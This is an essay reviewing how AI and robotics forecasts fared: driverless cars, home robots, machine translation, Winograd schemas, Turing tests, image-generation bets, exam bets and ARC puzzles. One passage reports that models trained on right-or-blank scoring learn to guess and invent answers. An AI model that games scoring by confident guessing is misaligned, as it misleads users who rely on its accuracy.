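Brooks explains in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build within months. Large-scale use usually takes another twenty years or more, and changing the economy takes over fifty. People go wrong when they see progress at one of these speeds and expect it at another. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

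Demonstrations leave out much of the work of running a driverless car service. A company needs factories, customer support and people to close doors that passengers leave open, and a problem that is rare for one car can hit a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a person a request to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

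This is convincing for cars and robots, but less so for software. Brooks says that software also typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and gives the operating system Linux as an example. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users within three years, because they already owned the phones and computers it ran on. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that everyone thinks their own time is different, which is a fair warning but not evidence that the cycles have stayed the same length.

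### Robots in the home

Moravec also gave dates for household robots. In 1991 he expected the first "universal robots" between 2000 and 2010, and said they would climb stairs, handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In the 1999 article he gave the date as 2010 and listed simpler chores, such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. Another timetable, *Robots*, gives 2020 as the date for universal robots that can do most simple chores.

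None of these robots arrived on time. Moravec did better with the robot vacuum cleaner, which he expected to be the first successful home robot. An earlier version of *Robots* predicted one for 2010 that would map the house, charge itself and empty its own dustbag. The first Roomba, in 2002, could do none of this, but a model that did all of it was on sale by 2018.

Computers reached the speed Moravec thought robots needed for simple chores, but the robots he predicted have not appeared, which is a problem for his theory. He thought that 5,000 million instructions a second, roughly a lizard's brainpower, would be enough for almost any such chore, and desktop computers had passed that speed by the mid-2000s. In 1999 he wrote that his theory would be in doubt if robots still could not master some skills after computers had matched the whole human brain. By his own estimate of the brain's power,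 affordable hardware reached that point only in 2025, so it is early to apply this test to human skills, but computers have been fast enough for a lizard's skills for twenty years.

Moravec thought that the robot's body was a solved problem and only the artificial brain was missing, but Brooks thinks neither problem is solved. He thinks that, apart from suction grippers, the robotic hands in wide use have hardly improved in forty years, and that current training methods largely ignore forces and inertia. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to feel how the person's weight is shifting. It also has to be strong, which makes it heavy and therefore dangerous if it falls. Many makers of humanoid robots are now building lighter ones, but these can't hold a person up.

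In July 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. That is a demanding test, and there has been partial progress towards it. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled robots for warehouses. But some makers of humanoids largely agree with him. At the end of 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted the technology chief of one of them, Agility Robotics, as saying that the company was still working out how to build a humanoid "that does useful work". According to Brooks, the companies' plans for robots in customers' homes all relied on people operating them remotely.

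Researchers have also been too optimistic about machines handling objects. In a 2016 survey, AI experts gave a median date of about 2021 for a machine that folds laundry as well as the best humans. Alexander scored the survey in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that this still had not happened.

The skeptics have been right so far about manual work in ordinary homes, where Moravec's paradox has held much longer than it did for vision. How much longer it will hold is uncertain. Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to assume that robots will improve slowly, because people once said the same about vision, and the main ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

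Brooks expects robot hands in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, but this will be hard to score because he also says they may improve markedly. In 2018 he made a clearer forecast, that no robot able to get around almost any American home would be on sale before 2030, even at a high price. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid robot company, who has said that such robots will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030.

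## Translation, meaning and common sense

In the 1950s many researchers expected that computers would soon be able to translate. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver sent about two hundred acquaintances a memorandum that prompted much of the early work. Many words have several meanings, but Weaver thought a program could find the right one by looking at enough of the words on either side.

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the team had picked the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, said that in five years, perhaps three, computers might well be translating in important fields. Oettinger (1963) blamed such hopes on "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and on the wishful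 thinking of potential users.

The best-known critic was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician whom MIT had hired in 1951 to work on machine translation. His *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) listed what the translator of a novel needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's life. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had given up hope that any machine could translate real literature acceptably, and aimed instead at technical prose. By 1960 he thought even machine translations of technical prose would need a human editor.

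### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

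Weaver's method fails here because the surrounding words don't indicate sizes. It can also mislead, since a program that takes "inkstand" as a sign of a writing pen will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but will make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen" and mistranslate it.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the situations where a person would.

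Bar-Hillel also warned that partial success looks more impressive than it is. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible word-by-word translations. If a program settles sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 (3⁴) remain. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, even though the work seems almost done by then.

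He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world and that no program would have enough of it in the foreseeable future. But he was wrong that "no imaginable program" could choose the correct meaning, since current language models choose "playpen." This famous example may be in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind.

Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified people, even for scientific texts. This was also wrong in substance. In the same passage, he described the view that the field would probably not escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach". This claim about method proved correct. Bar-Hillel did not expect the shift to statistical methods that followed, since *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*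 (1960), the longer survey to which he attached his pen example, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

### ALPAC and translation today

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for machine translation research had the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) review it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) had a large effect, though it was only 34 pages long plus twenty appendices (Hutchins 1996). The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, it wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect" (quoted by the translation company Pangeanic).

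Funding fell sharply afterwards, but some American projects continued, and ALPAC wanted more computer-based research on how language works. Its forecast about the near future proved correct. Nine years later, Locke still wrote in *Machine Translation* (1975), "Computers cannot predict meaning."

The first successes avoided the problem of the pen by keeping to narrow subjects. From 1977, the Canadian system Météo translated weather bulletins from English into French with little editing, because bulletins have a small vocabulary and take little background knowledge to translate. For broader subjects, researchers at IBM began estimating the most likely translation around 1990, using millions of sentences already translated by people, such as those in the records of the Canadian parliament. Google put a statistical system online in 2006 and moved to neural networks in 2016.

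In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English translations of news were as good as professional ones. Its judges had rated one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole articles, the translators preferred the human versions, partly because the machine made mistakes that could be seen only in the context of the full article. Language models can now process an entire document, and in 2024 they took most of the top places in the yearly machine translation (MT) competition, although the organisers' report still had "MT Is Not Solved Yet" in its title.

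For ordinary prose in widely used languages, fully automatic translation is now good enough for most purposes, as Dostert predicted, though it took decades longer than he expected. It is less reliable in languages with little text to learn from. People still check the output where mistakes would have serious consequences, so Bar-Hillel's "post-editor" is a real job more than sixty years later.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

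Bar-Hillel's example was a single sentence. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a whole test made of similar puzzles, and in 2012 he published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Their best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
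- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The sentences differ by only one word, so to tell which is meant, a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container to fit inside.

The designers tried to block every shortcut they could think of. The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right half the time. The designers also banned two kinds of sentence. The first is one in which only one answer makes sense with the key word, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. The second is one that a program could solve by counting which words occur together, such as a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar"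 and "fast" often appear together.

Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the only contest, held in 2016, had six entries. Most relied on hand-entered knowledge and did no better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first clearly better result on the original sentences to 2018. Systems beat the challenge less than two years later.

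| Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Winner of the contest, on 60 similar problems taken from published texts | 58% |
| 2018 | First to beat chance on the original sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | A language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A stronger language model, also with extra training | 90.1% |
| | People | About 95% |

Several researchers had predicted this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, whose guess about chess had been wrong, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Eduard Hovy, who specialized in how computers process language, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably beat the challenge. Vid Kocijan, who reached 72.5%, was a graduate student at the time.

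The test leaked clues, which some critics say is why the models passed, but the known leaks are too few to explain a score of 90%. Researchers found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences were solvable from word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to "get it repaired", and people repair roofs much more often than trees. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%. If the best 2019 model got all 37 right, it still answered about 89% of the others correctly.

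In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued that there were also subtler clues, that the scoring was lax, and that the models had learned answers from their training text. Scores dropped considerably when they corrected for these problems. One stricter method counts a pair only if the program gets both sentences right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 88% on pronoun puzzles without extra training on them. OpenAI found 132 of the puzzles in the model's training text, but GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on the puzzles that the search had not flagged, so memorisation explains little of the result.

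Kocijan and colleagues blame the leaks in part, but say their basic mistake was to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns as people do, by reasoning from common sense. They also covered too few kinds of knowledge and chose a test that was easy to mark over one that required explanations. In their view, the models learned enough patterns to solve the puzzles but showed little sign of reliable common sense.

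Whether or not that is right, the original prediction failed. Either the models passed the test without common sense, or they learned some from the statistics of text, which the designers had thought could not be enough. Kocijan and colleagues suggest distinguishing these possibilities by asking a system open questions about long documents, or by giving it a new task in words. Chatbots now handle such questions and tasks every day, though their answers are much harder to mark than a choice between a trophy and a suitcase.

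### Entering facts or learning them

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started Cyc, a project to build something very like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. People wrote down common sense as logical statements, and a program drew inferences from them. Any gap in the statements could lead to an odd conclusion. In one early story, a man named Fred was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people contain no electrical parts, and it treated Fred and his razor as one object, so it asked whether he was still a person while shaving.

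In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected it to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn mainly by reading, with people only helping. Both forecasts were wrong. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of facts and rules, about a hundred times his estimate, and people had entered much of it by hand. It had some commercial customers, but it never acquired the general common sense he had promised. Programs with hand-entered knowledge also failed in the 2016 Winograd contest, but that is weaker evidence against Cyc because the entrants had mostly added only the facts needed for the published examples.

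Lenat's assumption was common. Wright (2026) recalls believing in 1983, as most people in AI did, that someone would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Language models start with nothing like a dictionary. People seldom write that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen, but they write about lifting toys into playpens and carrying pens in shirt pockets. A network predicts millions of such sentences better if its settings reflect the sizes of things. Bar-Hillel was right that nobody could type in everything people know, but he didn't consider that a machine might learn much of it from what people had already written.

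### Turing's forecast for 2000

Turing introduced his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He forecast there that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questioning. This was a low bar and, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, it was not the pass mark for the test. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

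No program met even the modest threshold in Turing's forecast by 2000. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled ten of thirty judges. The other judges were right, a rate of 67%, so the program technically met the forecast. But judges could attribute its poor English and ignorance to the boy's age and nationality, and Kocijan and colleagues call the program "clearly non-intelligent".

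*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported a much better test. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, on a split screen, and then decided which one was human. The two groups of participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received a persona to play, an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

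| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. Even without it, they correctly identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa less than 70% of the time, as Turing had predicted. His forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. He also underestimated the memory required. He thought a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would be enough, an amount a home computer had in about 2000. LLaMa-3.1-405B takes about 6,500 times as much if each of its 405 billion parameters uses 16 binary digits.

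*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) suggests that time limits as short as five minutes explain such results. In a version without a limit, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. But *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new people and fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators still chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Time alone can't account for the difference, though the experiments also used different models.

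The interrogators' methods are a more serious limitation. Most of them made small talk, and they took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says he doesn't think Turing had these kinds of intelligence in mind, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". People also had to tell the models what sort of character would be convincing.

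Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This was wrong in 2000 and is still wrong. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a continuing dispute in which some people think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of thought, others think they passed without being intelligent, and others think they have not passed.

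### The bet for 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to the winner's chosen charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

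Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that human knowledge comes mostly from having a body, senses and feelings. He said people never write most of it down, so good questioning would expose a machine that had learned from books. He allowed that a machine might win *Jeopardy!*, as one did in 2011, or get a perfect score on a college entrance exam.

Kurzweil expected researchers to work out how the brain operates and copy its methods, using scanners the size of blood cells that he expected by 2027 at the latest. A machine built this way would then extend its language skills by reading. In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), he called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument and answered that machines would also learn by interacting with people.

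Neither man foresaw how machines would learn to converse. The scanners don't exist, and language models acquired their basic language skills by reading, a step Kurzweil had expected to come later. Kapor underestimated how much people's writing reveals about their bodies and feelings, at least for the purposes of a short chat. His argument may still hold for a two-hour conversation with a judge who knows what to ask, but no published experiment has tested that.

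Kurzweil's bet is still open. Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 525 forecasters, who together gave him an 85% chance of winning.

The ranking rule makes the result partly a matter of luck. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would pass the ranking part of a single trial only 56% of the time (9 in 16). A session has at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to win. Over three trials, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing the ranking part if it had to pass only once, and an 18% chance if it had to pass all three times.

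Kurzweil predicted the disputes over whether a machine had passed the Turing test. In "Passing the Turing Test", a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that the milestone would almost certainly not arrive as a single announcement that everyone accepted. When Eugene Goostman's makers announced a pass in 2014, he rejected it, although accepting it would have helped his side of the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

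## What language models would and would not do

Skeptics of language models usually published the exact prompts that a model got wrong. Anyone can give the same prompts to a newer model, so these examples are easy to check. The general claims behind them are harder to check, and they have sometimes remained accurate even after newer models got the examples right.

### Questions that text could not answer

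In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words with things outside the text. They imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two people on desert islands and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus can make small talk, but it has no useful answer when the other person, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a similar plea and on the words "Three plus five equals". It failed at both, and they argued that "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text, would be unable to do the sum.

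The claim about sums was already wrong when their paper appeared in July. OpenAI had reported in May that GPT-3, trained only on text, got practically all two-digit additions right after seeing some examples, though it got only about 9% of five-digit ones right. Two years later, ChatGPT gave sensible advice about bears. The general claim is harder to judge. If meaning is by definition a connection to the outside world, no answer a model gives can show that it has learned any, so the claim, like Searle's, can't be checked.

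Marcus tested language models on everyday knowledge. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 an unfinished sentence about dropping matches on logs and kindling. It ended "you typically start a", and GPT-2 continued with "ick". That August he and Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, published an article about GPT-3's failures. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." Davis also posted all 157 prompts they had tried, for which they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

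Newer models complete these sentences correctly, but their training text may have included discussions of them. LeCun's example avoids this problem. In January 2022 he told an interviewer that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer such questions, and its training text mostly ended in 2021, before he gave the example. The information was in the text, spread over many sentences about tables, trays and spilled drinks.

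In 2023 jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who scores AI forecasts every year, made a more careful skeptical prediction that models would learn the published example of a word puzzle but fail on similar ones. The puzzle asks for a list of twenty words in which exactly two words appear twice and two appear three times. At the start of 2026 jessicata marked the prediction false and admitted having underestimated progress, especially from models that reason at length before they answer.

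### Marcus's wall

In the March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that bigger networks had not brought real comprehension and that the gains from size might not last. The title is too vague to test. Later that year, in "Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?", he explained that by a wall he meant, above all, compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole means from its parts and how they fit together. He has also summed up his claim as one about scaling, that more training data alone would not fix faulty reasoning or invented facts.

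If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong. The claim about reasoning held up better, because much of the later improvement came from a different kind of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind a set of puzzles described below, considers such systems as important as the invention of language models. Marcus therefore had a point about scaling alone, but o1 was still a neural network and lacked the built-in machinery for handling symbols that he thought reliable reasoning required.

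His claim about invented facts, or "hallucinations", has held. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers gave a partial explanation. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that leaves blanks when it is unsure. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, although it gave no more right answers than o4-mini. Different training can therefore sharply reduce invented answers without increasing the number of right ones, but no company has shown a model that never invents anything.

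Marcus also publishes yearly forecasts. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would still reason unreliably and make things up, and it did. For 2024 he expected no robust cure for hallucinations, which was right, and "no massive advance", which is doubtful because o1 came out that year. In his forecasts for 2026, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

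That is a good record, but he scored it himself, and many of the predictions were that something would not happen within twelve months. Such forecasts are usually right even when a technology is improving fast. He was worse at judging the trend. In the same post he wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. Four months later, models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, a milestone most forecasters had expected at the end of 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

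### The raven and the key

The wall Marcus had in mind was easiest to see in generated images. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, compared it to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander guessed on his blog that such problems would go away after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that solving them would take something close to general intelligence. They bet $100, with terms that Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five descriptions and let it draw each one ten times:

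- stained glass showing a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

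Alexander would win if at least three descriptions each produced one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Model | Descriptions passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2, according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3, according to Alexander alone |
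| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won |

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but had to withdraw the claim. Forecasters on Metaculus were also overconfident. In answer to *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 of them put the chance at 90%. The question resolved no, giving a Brier score of 0.81. Chen, the head of Surge AI, showed better judgement in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, concluding that the 2023 models had failed but remaining confident that Alexander would win by 2025.

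The terms were generous. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of passing any one description and a 77% chance of winning the bet for Alexander. But ChatGPT did better than the terms required, getting all five right at the first attempt. Vitor's claim failed, since few if any people think the 2025 image model had general intelligence. Alexander's original guess of a few months was also too short by more than two years.

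In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but denies that this settles the general problem. Alexander's own test gives that view some support, since ChatGPT still made mistakes when he asked it for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He argues that people also lose track of long instructions they have heard only once, but the comparison isn't very convincing because the model had access to the instructions throughout. By mid-2025 image models could reliably combine a few elements but not many.

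### The economics exam

The economist Bryan Caplan had a more general reason for doubt. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam in labour economics, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him $500 that the grades would improve.

*AI Bet!* sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett picks, and grade its work as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A- on at least five of the six. Barnett can appeal to another economist about unfair questions or grading. He paid his $500 in advance, and the terms already account for expected inflation.

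Caplan expected AI to get a C on his exam in 2023, a B about three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best result in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He worried that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data, so he tried an exam for a course he had never taught. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the top score.

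Economist Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester had a different experience, reporting in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his final exams. It made similar mistakes for Caplan, earning 3 out of 10 on a simple question about supply and demand. But Caplan graded more generously, and some of his questions required only stating what a particular author had said.

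The bet formally remains open. Caplan declined to concede in 2023 because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right for a model that gets an A nine times out of ten, which would miss the five-out-of-six target 11% of the time. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett was also unsure that the models of the time could win. Models have improved greatly since then, and Caplan's forecast of their progress was already about six years too slow.

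### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test that would not reward knowledge a model had picked up from millions of pages, as an exam can. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. To measure this he made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, such as "fill every closed green outline with yellow". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so people can solve them without training.

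Chollet thought that language models mostly retrieve patterns they have memorised and would do badly on his ARC test. He was right for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In June 2024 he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for a solution, under the slogan that progress towards general AI had stalled. Six months later a preview of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. He accepted this as a real advance but denied that o3 was generally intelligent. He predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, and the released version of o3 scored about 3%.

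| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | o3 preview, December 2024: 76–88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: 3% | Best offline system, 2025: 24%; 2026: 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7: under 1% | Best models, December 2026: 81% with the standard set-up, 100% with makers' own |

Models needed five years to do well on the first version, about a year on the second and six months on the third. The third consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that models scored under 1% in the spring. In July 2026 the next OpenAI model reached 7.8%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls this figure "scandalous", but says the newest models are fantastic at code and can easily refute an Erdős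 conjecture.

Part of the problem was the standard test set-up, which lets a model carry over only the notes it chooses to keep from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long sessions. But three times 7.8% is less than a quarter, so most of the later gain came from better models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September with the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's. It used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

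In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same set-up and 100% with OpenAI's. That difference of about thirty points makes it hard to measure the model's intelligence with a single number.

Chollet also expected a solution to combine neural networks with a search for short programs that reproduce the examples, which is close to what Marcus has long recommended. Many successful systems work like this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87% on the second version's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test a program to transform the grids, and another process checks and revises their answers. GPT-6 Astra likewise wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand it made up. Chollet and Marcus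 were right that symbols would help, but neither expected the language model itself to write the symbolic part.

The scores may also be a weaker measure of general ability than Chollet hoped. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 36% on the second version's public leaderboard, though nobody would call it generally intelligent. In 2024 Chollet said that general AI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. He never set a particular score as the standard. The fourth version, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Since that is hard for most people too, the change suggests that good puzzles of the old kind are running out.

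### Promises for 2025

Enthusiasts made their boldest claims about language models with very short deadlines.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | First part arguable, second part missed |
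| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, on the same occasion | In twelve months, AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed |
| An anonymous account on X, 2025 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | End of 2025 | Best score about 37% |

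Musk's claim that AI would be "smarter than any one human" is vague. jessicata calls it "mostly false" but finds it difficult to judge because models' abilities are so uneven. By the end of 2025, models had more factual knowledge than any person and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But models from spring 2026 still failed at small games that ordinary people can solve, so the claim was wrong on any ordinary reading. Marcus had offered to bet $1 million against it, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, but Musk did not reply.

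On 31 August 2026 Musk forecast that by the end of 2027 AI will do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, excluding only work on physical materials. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with a later date. The new claim is stronger, because a machine could be smarter than any person overall without being better at every digital task. Between these two predictions, in 2025, Musk said that an AI smarter than any human at anything would come that year or "next year for sure", which puts the deadline at the end of this month.

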